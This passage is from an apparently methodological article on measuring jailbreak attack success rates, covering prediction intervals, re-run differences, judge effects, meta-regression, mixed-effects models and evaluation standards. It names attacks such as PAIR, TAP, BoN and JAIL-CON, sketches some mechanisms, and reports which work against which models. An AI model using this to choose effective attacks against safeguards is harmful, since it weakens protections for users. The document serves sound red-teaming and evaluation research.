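The prediction interval works well when real differences are much larger than sampling error, as they often are for jailbreak rates. For PAIR, the variance between targets was about 40 times the typical sampling variance, and every target faced the same 200 requests. ReNeLLM's interval of 92% to 99.8% is less reliable and probably too narrow. That attack failed on so few requests that sampling error was probably as large as the real differences, which puts it closer to the lower half of the table.

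A method with good average coverage can still produce poor individual intervals. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, examined how coverage varied across simulated meta-analyses. One method they tested, the parametric bootstrap, simulates the uncertainty in *τ* instead of relying on a *t*-distribution. Its average coverage stayed close to 95% even with three to five studies. But with five studies and high heterogeneity, about 60% of its intervals contained more than 99% of the true effects, and a few that contained only 20% to 60% brought the average down to 95%.

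PAIR's interval, from 4.5% to 98%, has the same problem. The five rates leave *τ* uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9. If the estimated average is right, PAIR's interval contains practically every target when the true *τ* is 0.6, but only about 78% of them when it is 2.9.

Statisticians disagree about the minimum number of studies for a prediction interval. The Cochrane Handbook encourages prediction intervals when there are at least five studies and the funnel plot isn't asymmetric. Mátrai and colleagues advise against them with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if *I*² is under 50%. Under the stricter rule, a report should list PAIR's five rates instead of presenting their prediction interval as a reference distribution.

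IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) argue in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* that the intervals should be reported anyway. They recalculated 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had a statistically significant average effect and some heterogeneity. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction, which the confidence interval did not show. They acknowledge that the prediction interval is imprecise when studies are few or small and that it applies only to similar settings.

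Mátrai and colleagues read the 72% differently. The meta-analyses in that collection had a median of four studies, and intervals from so few studies are usually wider than the true spread. Likewise, a very wide interval from five jailbreak targets is a good reason not to call a new rate unusual, but it is weak evidence that true rates range from 4.5% to 98%.

### Thirty attacks run again

No one appears to have published a random-effects meta-analysis of jailbreak success rates. *Jailbreak Foundry* comes closest to providing a usable reference distribution, but it covers only how far a published rate moves when another team repeats the test.

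Fang and colleagues took 30 attacks from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. One language model turned each paper into a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line without running it. This cycle repeated until the third model found no deviations or the permitted rounds ran out. The whole process took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

They then tested each attack in a setting from its original paper, usually the one with the most recent GPT model. They matched the target, requests, attack parameters and, where feasible, the judge. For three attacks, they used GPT-4o in place of the original human judges.

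The re-run rate was higher than the published rate for 14 attacks, lower for 14 and equal for two. SATA-MLM had the largest rise, from 68% to 88%, and ISA the largest fall, from 72% to 56%. Three of the printed differences do not match the two columns of rates. They should be +1.8 points for QueryAttack (printed as +1.2), −4.2 for RTS-Attack (printed as −2.2) and −9.5 for TrojFill (printed as −6.3). The published mean difference of +0.26 points agrees with the columns, so the calculation below uses the rates in the columns.

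Let *d̄* be the mean difference and *s* the standard deviation of the *n* differences. If the differences are roughly normal, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

$$\bar d\pm t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

With *d̄* = 0.26, *s* = 8.23, *n* = 30 and *t* = 2.045, the prediction interval is −16.9 to +17.4 points. If a paper reports 75%, a careful re-run that gets 65% differs by an ordinary amount, but one that gets 50% falls outside the interval and would need an explanation.

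This interval is much more useful than PAIR's because it comes from 30 attacks instead of five targets, and each difference is between two rates from nearly the same setup. It also helps in judging small leads. The 5.8-point gap between the published rates for QueryAttack and Past-Tense is smaller than one standard deviation of the differences between each attack's published and re-run rates.

### What the ±17 points leave out

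The average of nearly zero hides a pattern. Half of the attacks had published rates above 90%, and these could not rise much.

| Attacks | Number | Mean difference | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | +0.3 | −17 to +17 |
| Published rate above 90% | 15 | −3.2 | −14 to +7 |
| Published rate of 90% or less | 15 | +3.7 | −17 to +25 |
| Original code available | 22 | +2.0 | −16 to +20 |
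| Paper only | 8 | −4.5 | −17 to +8 |

A reader checking a published attack success rate of 95% should therefore expect a somewhat lower rate from a re-run, partly because rates can't exceed 100%. Unusually high results also tend to include some luck, which a second test doesn't repeat, and reporting the best configuration adds to this effect.

The rows for code show a different source of variation. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. Access to code can therefore change a re-run's result by about 20 points and bring it above the published one. For SATA-MLM, they attribute the 20-point rise partly to stronger retries, so the new version was not quite the same attack.

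The team also treated shortfalls and overshoots differently. If a re-run fell more than 10 points short, another coding agent looked for faults, and the team kept the repaired version only if it scored at least as well. The team did no similar check for faults that made an attack too successful. Six attacks went through the repair process, and their average gap beforehand was −16.2 points. If the team had used those first results instead of the final ones, the mean of all 30 differences would have been about −1.8, and the interval would have been at least as wide as −23 to +19.

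Sampling error accounts for an unknown part of the spread. Of the 23 re-runs on AdvBench, 16 gave success rates that were even whole-number percentages, as tests with 50 requests would. If the true rate were 85%, the difference between two independent tests of that size would have a standard deviation of 7.1 points from sampling error alone. With 520 requests per test, it would be only about 2.2 points. The prediction interval of ±17 points may therefore be too wide for large tests.

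Some of the 30 attacks are also variants of each other, such as the two versions of SATA and the two of WordGame, so they provide less information than 30 unrelated attacks would. All the re-runs come from one team and one coding system. A different team might produce larger differences or a consistent shift in one direction.

Readers who want more certainty can use a tolerance interval, which contains at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. Assuming a normal distribution, the interval that contains at least 95% of re-runs with 95% confidence is about −21 to +21 points. Higgins and colleagues mention Chebyshev's inequality as a fallback that needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. At least 95% of any distribution lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean, which here gives roughly ±37 points. That range is too wide to be much use.

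### Ten targets under one harness

Fang and colleagues next ran all 30 attacks against 10 targets with one harness, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Each attack kept its default parameters, so the number of attempts allowed still differed between attacks.

| Target | Mean over 30 attacks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% (six attacks) | 94% |
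| gpt-oss-120b | 9.1% | 0% (15 attacks) | 82% |

These differences are far larger than those between published and re-run rates. They also follow no simple order from weak attacks to strong ones. JAIL-CON-CIT, which interleaves a harmful task with a harmless one, succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-5.1, 100% against Qwen3-14B and 0% against gpt-oss-120b. Attacks that use formal structures averaged 65.2% success against GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% against gpt-oss-120b.

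Fang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that a target has no single robustness score, only a profile of weaknesses to particular mechanisms. Their data support this for the targets tested. For GPT-5.1, success rates vary widely even within one type of attack. The 11 attacks that disguise a request and have the target reconstruct it averaged 26.0%, but two variants of JAIL-CON scored 94% and 90%, and the other nine attacks averaged about 11%.

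### Why a normal curve describes this badly

The published figures for gpt-oss-120b imply a standard deviation of at least 17 points around the mean of 9.1%. A normal curve with these values would put 95% of attack success rates between −25% and 43%, and about 30% below zero. It would also make a rate of 82% almost impossible, although one of only 30 attacks reached it.

Using log-odds prevents negative rates, but half of the results are zeros, and a zero shows only that the true rate is low. With 50 requests, a zero is compatible with any true rate up to about 7%. The usual continuity correction would replace a zero with 1% for 50 requests and 0.1% for 520. The estimated spread, and therefore the interval's upper limit, would then depend on how many requests the team used.

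The normal model describes a mixture of attacks with very different success rates poorly. Suppose a target detects half of all attacks, which therefore succeed on 1% of requests, while the other half succeed on 80%. On the log-odds scale, the mean is −1.6 and the standard deviation is 3.0. The normal model would give a median rate of 17% and a 95% range from 0.06% to 98.6%. A new result of 17% would then look typical, even though no attack has a rate near that.

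The range does contain both groups, which fits the simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, where average coverage hardly changed when the true effects were skewed or had two peaks. The wrong shape is therefore less of a problem for the interval's outer limits than it first seems. It is a serious problem for estimates taken from inside the interval, such as the typical rate or the percentile of a new result, which are what most people want from a reference distribution.

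More flexible models exist, including mixtures of normal curves. But as Higgins and colleagues point out, a typical meta-analysis has too few studies to determine the distribution's shape, and predictions from these models can depend heavily on which studies are included. For one target with 30 attacks, a plot of the 30 rates is simpler and shows more of the data.

### The dispute over pooling unlike studies

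Researchers debated whether to average studies that differ this much long before language models existed. In 1977, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined 375 controlled studies of psychotherapy and found that the average treated patient did better than about three quarters of untreated people. The studies covered different therapies, patients and measures of improvement. Hans Eysenck, who had argued since the 1950s that there was no good evidence that psychotherapy worked, replied with an article called "An Exercise in Mega-Silliness." He objected that the average mixed good studies with bad ones and treated unlike things as alike. Glass answered the complaint about mixing apples and oranges by saying that it makes sense for someone who wants to know about fruit.

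Both had a point, and which point applies depends on the question. Glass was asking about psychotherapy in general, so a broad collection suited him, but someone choosing a treatment for a phobia would have needed a narrower one.

Jailbreak researchers have mostly sided with Eysenck, at least in their formal reviews. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a systematic review of evaluation and safety failures in language models, does not pool its results because the benchmarks, threat models and judges differ too much for a meaningful average. Its evidence also included governance disclosures and theoretical frameworks, so it was more varied than a collection of jailbreak tests alone.

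People still form an average when no one calculates one for them. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs* states that automated attacks routinely reach 90–99% on open-weight models and that black-box attacks reach 80–94% on proprietary ones. A reader could easily mistake these ranges for a reference distribution, although they have no weights and no stated population. Yet the 30 attacks averaged 29.5% against GPT-5.1, which is proprietary. Fitting a formal model would at least have required listing the studies and estimating how much they differ.

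However, one difference between the two fields favors Eysenck's side here. The psychotherapy studies had control groups, so a lenient measure of improvement raised the results of both treated and untreated patients, and much of its effect cancelled out in the comparison. An attack success rate has no such control, so a lenient judge raises it directly.

This suggests pooling differences instead of rates. The re-run interval already uses differences, subtracting each published rate from a rate measured in nearly the same setup. Analysts could also pool the differences between two attacks in the same paper, or between an attack and the no-attack baseline. Judge errors would not cancel completely, because they can vary by attack, but the differences would be more comparable than the raw rates.

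Pooling raw rates is defensible when the setups differ in only one feature, as in the PAIR example, or when the aim is to describe the literature, for instance to show that half of the 30 papers' results were above 90%. The average of results from mixed setups should not serve as the expected rate for a new model.

### Attackers adapt and targets change

Attackers and developers both read jailbreak papers, so the population of attacks and models changes in response to the results, unlike a disease studied in a medical meta-analysis.

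Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, which lowers their success rates but may not affect the rates for new attacks. Attackers can also revise methods that have stopped working. Fang and colleagues note that researchers retune older attacks or combine them into stronger variants, so a fixed set of attacks gradually understates what attackers can achieve. The top of a prediction interval is therefore not an upper bound on the success rate of a future attack.

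The prediction interval would not be a bound on attack success even if nothing changed. A 95% interval is meant to leave out 5% of cases, and an attacker can choose a method rather than draw one at random. Against gpt-oss-120b, two of the 30 attacks succeeded on more than half of the requests. An attacker who picked five of the 30 at random would have a 31% chance of including at least one of those two. An attacker who tried all 30 would find both, so the average success rate of 9% is of little use to someone defending against that attacker.

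Target models also change over time. A reference distribution built from tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with its average attack success rate of 78.8%, would make almost any result on GPT-5.1 look like a major safety improvement. GPT-5.1 was itself about a year old by December 2026. An interval therefore needs a date and a list of the target versions behind it, and it needs to be recalculated when the attacks or targets change.

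### Questions the interval can and cannot answer

| Question | Value of the interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a careful re-run at 60% conflict with a published 90%? | Informative | The gap of 30 points is well outside the ±17 |
| Does a published lead of five points show that one attack is stronger? | Informative | Re-running a single attack often moves its rate by that much |
| Is 85% low for ReNeLLM on a similar target in the same setup? | Informative, but approximate | Its rates were close together, though the interval is probably too narrow |
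| Is 30% low for PAIR on a similar target in the same setup? | Uninformative | The range from 4.5% to 98% rules out almost nothing |
| How will a new attack do against GPT-5.1? | Uninformative | Rates already run from 0% to 94% |
| What is a typical success rate for a jailbreak? | Misleading | The answer depends on an arbitrary mix of attacks, targets and judges |
| At which percentile does a new attack rank on a target with two groups of rates? | Misleading | A normal curve puts the typical rate where there may be no attacks |
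| Is a new model safer because its rate is below an interval from papers with other judges? | Misleading | The judge alone could explain the difference |
| What is the highest rate that future attackers could reach? | Misleading | Attackers adapt and can choose the best method |

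## Find which parts of the setup drive the differences

PAIR's prediction interval of 4.5% to 98% shows that its success rate varies widely between targets, but not why. If analysts could trace such variation to particular parts of the setup, they could adjust for those parts and compare rates from different papers more fairly.

### Subgroup analysis and meta-regression

A subgroup analysis sorts studies by one feature, such as the judge, and pools each group separately. Meta-regression does this with an equation, which can also handle several features at once and numerical features such as the attempt budget. With one feature, the model is

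$$y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1x_i+u_i+e_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if study *i* has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and *β*<sub>1</sub> is the average difference in log-odds between the two groups. The other terms are the same as in the random-effects model, except that *τ* now covers only the variation the feature doesn't explain.

For PAIR's five targets, setting *x* to 1 for the two gpt-oss models and 0 for the others gives a *β*<sub>1</sub> of about −1.8 and lowers *τ* from 1.02 to 0.17, so *x* appears to account for nearly all of the differences among the targets. The regression can't show that the gpt-oss models' reasoning is the cause, because *x* stands for everything that sets them apart, including their training data and safety training.

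### When two features change together

The same problem arises when papers differ in several parts of the setup at once. Take four invented papers about the same attack:

| Papers | Judge | Attempts | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Keyword matching | 20 | 82% | 1.5 |
| C and D | Language model | 1 | 38% | −0.5 |

The gap is 2.0 on the log-odds scale. Keyword matching and the larger attempt budget together account for it, but any split between them fits the data equally well. Different splits imply very different success rates for keyword matching with one attempt, which nobody tested.

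| Effect of keyword matching | Effect of 20 attempts | Predicted rate for keyword matching with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 62% |
| 0 | 2 | 38% |
| −1 | 3 | 18% |

No number of additional papers of the same two kinds would separate the two effects. They would only make the estimate of their sum more precise. A fifth paper that used keyword matching with one attempt would separate them in principle, but the separation would depend on that paper alone. If the papers' true rates also varied for other reasons, with a *τ* of 1.02 as for PAIR, the estimated effect of the judge would have a 95% margin of about ±2.4 even with no sampling error, which is too wide to tell an effect of 0 from an effect of 2.

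Differences between published jailbreak papers are harder to trace to a single choice than those in this example. QueryAttack and Past-Tense differ in target, requests, temperature, budget and success criterion. Some choices also change together, because a benchmark such as HarmBench supplies both the requests and the judge. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, while 18 left the definition to the judge model, so changing the judge in those 18 also changes the success criterion.

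### Crossed experiments

A crossed experiment avoids this by testing every combination of the factors under study and keeping everything else fixed. In the invented example, one team would run the attack with one attempt and with 20, and score both sets of responses with both judges.

Wan and colleagues applied eight evaluators to the same set of responses, which came from two attacks on each of two models. One attack was GCG, and the other disables refusals by removing a direction in the model's internal activations. All eight evaluators gave the second attack a higher success rate, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Some evaluators also disagreed on which of the two models had the higher success rate under GCG.

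Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied the instructions that tell a red-teamer what to look for. They combined five instruction templates from real exercises with three kinds of harm and three levels of detail about the harm, which gave 45 instruction sets. They used each set to generate 100 attacks on each of five targets, keeping the attacking model, attack method and judge the same. Success rates were higher when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very specifically than at the middle level of detail.

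Differences between templates can't explain that result, because every template appeared at every level of detail. The evidence on other properties is weaker, because each was tied to particular templates. Instructions with examples had higher success rates and those with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones, but with only five templates, other differences between them could be responsible.

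Crossing also reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, the attack that teaches Mistral-7B a letter code has two settings, the number of letters the code leaves unchanged and the number of teaching examples. Four of the 36 configurations show the problem:

| Letters left unchanged | One teaching example | Two teaching examples |
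|---|---|---|
| 5 of 26 | 28% | 0% |
| All 26 | 81% | 80% |

A second teaching example lowers the attack success rate by 28 points with one code and by 1 point with the other. Testing only one code would give a misleading estimate of the effect of teaching examples.

### A breakdown of 72 success rates

Nguyen and colleagues also used a crossed design when they scored eight attacks on three models with three evaluators. This gives 72 success rates, excluding those for the unmodified requests. Their total variation splits exactly into a part for each factor and each combination of factors.

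The total sum of squares adds up the squared differences between each rate and the overall mean, which is 38.4%. With rates written as fractions, it is 8.68. The evaluator's part uses the three evaluator means, each of which covers 24 rates:

$$24\left[(0.683-0.384)^2+(0.200-0.384)^2+(0.268-0.384)^2\right]=3.28$$

This is 38% of the total.

The evaluator-by-attack part measures how far the results differ from what adding the separate evaluator and attack effects would predict. The low-resource-language attack averages 53.8% over all evaluators, 15.4 points above the overall mean. The Qwen3 evaluator averages 11.6 points below that mean. Adding both effects to the mean predicts 42.2% for this attack under Qwen3, but the observed rate is 2.7%, almost 40 points lower. Squaring all 24 such gaps, counting each three times (once per model), and summing them gives 1.85, or 21% of the total.

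| Source of variation | All three evaluators | Without keyword matching |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 38% | 2% |
| Attack | 13% | 10% |
| Model | 13% | 18% |
| Evaluator by attack | 21% | 45% |
| Attack by model | 6% | 12% |
| Evaluator by model | 3% | 4% |
| Remainder | 5% | 9% |

When all three evaluators are included, the choice of evaluator affects the measured success rate more than the attack or the model does. Most of this effect comes from keyword matching, which counts far more successes than the other two. Without keyword matching, the choice of evaluator alone explains almost none of the variation, because the fine-tuned classifier and Qwen3 have similar average success rates (20.0% and 26.8%). But their results differ on which attacks work, and these differences account for 45% of the remaining variation.

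Adding a fixed number of points to each judge's rates would not make them comparable. Adding 6.8 points to every classifier rate would make the two judges' averages equal, but the low-resource-language attack would then score 69.5% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3, and the persuasion attack would score 13.5% and 52.7%.

### What the shares depend on

The breakdown describes these 72 rates and does not estimate how much the choice of evaluator matters in general. Nguyen and colleagues chose the three evaluators rather than sampling them from a population, and removing one reduced the share attributed to the choice of evaluator from 38% to 2%.

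The shares also depend on the scale. On the log-odds scale, after adding 0.5 to the counts of successes and failures, the evaluator's share is 31% and the evaluator-by-attack share is 23%. Without keyword matching, they are 3% and 39%, so the conclusion about offsets holds on both scales. Sampling error from using only 50 requests is small, at roughly 2% of the total on the percentage scale.

An interaction can matter even when it accounts for little of the variation. In the full letter-code grid, the interaction between the two settings accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success rates, because the code that changes no letters succeeds far more often than the others. Yet adding a second teaching example eliminated all successes for three of the six codes.

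Each factor in the breakdown also combines several choices. "Model" includes generation settings, since Qwen3-8B ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the other two at 0.8. "Attack" includes the budget, which was one response per request for DeepInception and up to 25 for rewriting. On Vicuna, under the Qwen3 evaluator, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five responses per request and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, with at most five responses. DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. They note that this doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points.

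Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 responses from a general safety benchmark. Each model judged every response eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. Disagreement between judges about which particular responses were safe accounted for 43.9% of the variation, the largest share. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Using one judge instead of several would roughly double the variance of the estimated rate.

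These were mostly easy cases, since the judges labeled 94% of responses safe and the benchmark did not use jailbreaks. The judges' share of the variation is also unstable, rising from 44% to 87% when Messing switched to a log-odds model, although the sources of variation kept the same general order.

### Compare attacks within one harness

If a team runs two attacks in the same harness, both success rates are measured with the same requests, judge, budget and target. Comparing the two rates removes any effect these conditions have equally on both. The usual measure is the log odds ratio, which is one attack's log-odds of success minus the other's.

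He et al. provide such pairs for five targets. All the rates below are from the 200 HarmBench requests, with a limit of 100 target calls.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | BoN | TAP vs. PAIR, log odds ratio | BoN vs. PAIR, log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 91.5% | 96.0% | 1.02 | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.0% | 58.0% | 92.0% | 0.69 | 2.81 |
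| gpt-oss-120b | 30.5% | 22.5% | 71.0% | −0.41 | 1.72 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 85.0% | 54.5% | 0.44 | −1.11 |

Across the targets, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 1.02 for PAIR and 1.66 for TAP, but only 0.80 for the difference between them. The difference varies less because PAIR and TAP tend to succeed and fail on the same targets (the correlation between their log-odds is about 0.93).

TAP did better than PAIR on four targets and worse on gpt-oss-120b. The log odds ratio for gpt-oss-120b is −0.41, with a 95% interval of about −0.86 to 0.04 if we treat the two rates as independent, so that reversal could be sampling error. TAP's lead does vary across targets, since the gap between the log odds ratios of 1.77 and −0.41 is far too large for sampling error alone. The average log odds ratio is 0.70, or about twice PAIR's odds of success. With only five targets, the 95% confidence interval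 for the average is about −0.3 to 1.7, which includes zero.

Comparing attacks within a harness does not always reduce the spread. The log odds ratios between BoN and PAIR have a standard deviation of 1.46, which is larger than that of either attack's log-odds. BoN did well on the gpt-oss models, where PAIR did poorly, and did poorly on GPT-4o, where PAIR did well. The two attacks' log-odds have a correlation of only about 0.2, so subtracting one from the other removes little of the variation. Fang and colleagues found similar reversals when they tested 30 attacks on 10 targets.

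Even when two attacks are scored by the same judge, the difference between them may not hold under other judges. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the low-resource-language attack's success rate is 34 points higher than persuasion's under keyword matching and 56 points higher under the classifier, but 50 points lower under Qwen3. Subtracting one attack's rate from the other's doesn't remove this evaluator-by-attack interaction, because the judge affects each attack's rate differently.

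### When network meta-analysis could help

Network meta-analysis combines comparisons from different studies, including studies that tested different pairs. Suppose one paper compares TAP with PAIR and another compares BoN with PAIR. If *d* is a log odds ratio, the indirect comparison of TAP with BoN is

$$d_{\text{TAP vs. BoN}}=d_{\text{TAP vs. PAIR}}-d_{\text{BoN vs. PAIR}}$$

Each paper only needs to test all its own attacks the same way. The two papers can have different average success rates, as long as whatever causes the difference affects both attacks in a pair equally.

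The method relies on transitivity, the assumption that each comparison would give about the same result in the other paper's setup. The table shows how the estimate can go wrong when this assumption fails. Suppose the first paper had tested only Llama-3.1-8B and the second only GPT-4o. The indirect estimate would be 1.02 − (−1.11), or about 2.1, which gives TAP more than eight times BoN's odds of success. But when both attacks are run on the same model, TAP has less than half of BoN's odds on Llama-3.1-8B and almost five times BoN's odds on GPT-4o.

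Network meta-analysis could therefore be useful for a collection of jailbreak papers that meets these conditions:

- The papers share comparison attacks, run in the same configuration.
- Within each paper, every attack has the same requests, targets, judge and budget.
- The targets and judges are similar across papers, or each comparison appears with enough of them to estimate how much it varies.
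- Some papers compare the same attacks directly, so that analysts can check the indirect estimates.

An established attack with a moderate success rate would usually be a better common comparison between papers than the unmodified request. Well-defended models often refuse every unmodified request, and a success rate of zero makes the log odds ratio depend heavily on the continuity correction. Judge errors can also differ between plain and disguised requests.

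### Model the individual responses

An overall success rate doesn't show which requests succeeded. A mixed-effects model keeps this information by treating each response, or each rating of a response, as a separate observation. It includes fixed effects for factors of interest, such as the model being tested, and random effects for requests and raters, which it treats as samples from larger populations.

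Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used this approach for 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images and half text-only. Four models answered every prompt, and 17 people rated the answers, producing 47,408 ratings. A simplified version of their model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ijm}}{1-p_{ijm}}=\beta_m+a_i+b_j$$

where *p<sub>ijm</sub>* is the probability that rater *j* labels model *m*'s answer to request *i* a success, *β<sub>m</sub>* is the model's effect, *a<sub>i</sub>* describes how easily the request succeeds, and *b<sub>j</sub>* describes how readily the rater counts an answer as harmful. The full version also includes the attack strategy, the type of harm and whether the prompt has an image.

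The variance was 3.67 between requests and 0.43 between raters, giving standard deviations of 1.92 and 0.66. If a combination has a 20% chance of success for an average request and rater, the chance is 63% for a request one standard deviation easier to jailbreak and 3.5% for a request one standard deviation harder. For an average request, a rater one standard deviation from the average changes the chance only to 33% or 11%.

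The study also found that the effect of removing the image depended on the model, which the overall rates don't show. Text-only prompts had a slightly higher success rate overall, 35% compared with 31% for prompts with an image. But removing the image raised the log-odds of success by 2.39 for GPT-4o and lowered them by about 1.0 for Qwen VL Plus.

The uncertainty estimates for these effects are probably too small. Each answer received about 16 ratings, but the statistical model has no random effect for individual answers. If GPT-4o happened to give one unusually harmful answer, the statistical model would treat all the ratings of that answer as largely independent evidence about GPT-4o. Adding a random effect for each answer would fix this.

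*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four newer models in English and Mexican Spanish, this time using a Bayesian model to analyze the results. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.74 between requests and about 1.2 between the estimates for the four models. For a single response, the request therefore mattered more than the model. Averaging over 50 randomly chosen requests would reduce the standard deviation due to requests to about 0.25, so the bigger risk is comparing test sets that researchers selected in different ways.

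Language changed the ranking of the models. Pixtral Large had the highest attack success rate in English, with 50.5% to Qwen Omni's 31.2%, but in Spanish Qwen Omni led Pixtral Large, 35.6% to 32.0%. Ford and colleagues argue that more lenient Spanish-speaking raters can't explain this, because leniency would move all the models' rates in the same direction.

That rules out a uniform difference between raters, but nine people rated only the English answers and nine others rated only the Spanish ones. If the two groups disagreed mainly about the kinds of answers that Pixtral tends to give, the ranking could change even if the models behaved the same in both languages. Language and rater group vary together, like judge and budget in the invented papers. A more sophisticated statistical model can't separate their effects, but having bilingual raters score both sets of answers could.

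### Hierarchical models from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

Two government bodies have recommended models of this kind for AI evaluations in general. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for data with several levels, such as responses within requests and requests within topics. Its main advantage is partial pooling, which pulls estimates based on little data toward the average of their group.

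For example, suppose the average harm category has a success rate of 50%, and the categories' true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. If an attack succeeds on 9 of 10 requests in one category, partial pooling lowers the estimate from 90% to about 74%. If it succeeds on 90 of 100, the estimate falls only to 88%. Partial pooling is useful for request sets with only ten requests per category.

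*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, applies similar statistical models to automated judges. The predictors include properties of the judge and of the response, such as its length, so a team can estimate a judge's biases and compare the tested models in the same analysis. For jailbreaks, the statistical model should also include the judge-by-attack interaction, since a single bias term per judge is the same for every attack.

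*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests mixed-effects models on results from 22 language models on three general benchmarks. The summary in NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the second are wider because they account for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

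An attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests likewise needs a wider interval if it is used to estimate the rate for harmful requests in general. The estimate also depends on the AdvBench requests being similar to other harmful requests.

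## Standardize the setup and state the robustness claim

Two teams can each standardize their own tests and still get different results. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used their Security Cube evaluation framework to run 13 attacks on ten models with HarmBench requests. Against Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 37.0% of the time and BoN 11.0%. He and colleagues, who also used HarmBench requests, got 79.5% for PAIR and 96.0% for BoN against Llama-3.1-8B with 100 calls per request. The different model version may explain part of the gap, but the order of the two attacks also reversed. The success rates are therefore comparable only within each team's tests.

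### What to fix, vary or disclose

A standard should remove differences that come from the measurement, such as two judges labeling the same response differently. It should keep differences that an attacker or user would also encounter, such as a product's output filter or an attacker getting 100 attempts instead of one, because these change the risk itself.

| Setting | Treatment | In practice |
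|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Fix | One written definition with borderline examples |
| Judge | Fix | Same model, instructions and cutoff, checked against human labels and a second judge |
| Counting of attempts | Fix | Every target response counts, including refusals and blocked answers |
| Size of the budget | Vary | Rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Output length | Fix | A limit that cuts off very few answers, with the share it cuts off |
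| Request mix | Fix | The same requests, or the same category weights |
| Harm category | Vary | A rate for each category |
| Attack type and configuration | Vary | A rate for each attack, with the best and mean configuration |
| Target | Vary | Exact version, with the system prompt and filters that users get |
| Temperature and reasoning level | Fix where possible | The product's default, or the nearest equivalent |
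| Helper model, software version, test date | Disclose | Names, versions and dates |

"Vary" here means to test several values and report the spread. Averaging over attacks would hide that spread. In Xu and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025, had almost the same average attack success rate, 23.2% and 23.6%. But PAIR succeeded 14.0% of the time against Claude and 54.5% against Gemini, while ReNeLLM succeeded 79.5% against Claude and 27.0% against Gemini.

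Some settings can't be fully standardized because providers offer different options. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosted models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They allowed up to 128,000 output tokens for two models, 30,000 for another and 8,192 for the other four. Readers can tell that the unequal limits probably mattered little because the team checked for truncation under the lowest limit and found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

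Using the same judge in every test removes one source of disagreement but doesn't make the judge accurate. When keyword matching is excluded from the breakdown of Nguyen and colleagues' 72 rates, the remaining evaluators differ mainly on which attacks worked, so choosing one of them as the standard also determines how the attacks rank.

### What current efforts standardize

Research frameworks mostly standardize software and metrics. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks only by success rate, so Security Cube adds measures such as cost, transfer to other models and stability.

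A metric with a standard name can still be unclear. Xu and colleagues treat an attack as more stable when the standard deviation of its results is lower. Their published values for single questions match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no outcomes. That is zero whether all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail, so an attack that never works would get a perfect stability score. Similarly, a value of 0.30 can mean one success or nine.

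*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides 342 requests in 12 risk categories, 19 attacks, 29 defenses and 19 evaluation methods, which users select in configuration files. One attack, one defense and one evaluation method can be combined in more than 10,000 ways, so "tested with TeleAI-Safety" doesn't identify a setup unless a paper using it includes the configuration file. The success rate formula usefully counts a response only if it both violates the safety policy and addresses the original request. But the formula covers one response per request, although some of the included attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, make many attempts.

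Readers can use the strict matching rule in Hong and colleagues' review of prompt security to decide when to reject a comparison, but the rule doesn't provide a common setup for two teams to use.

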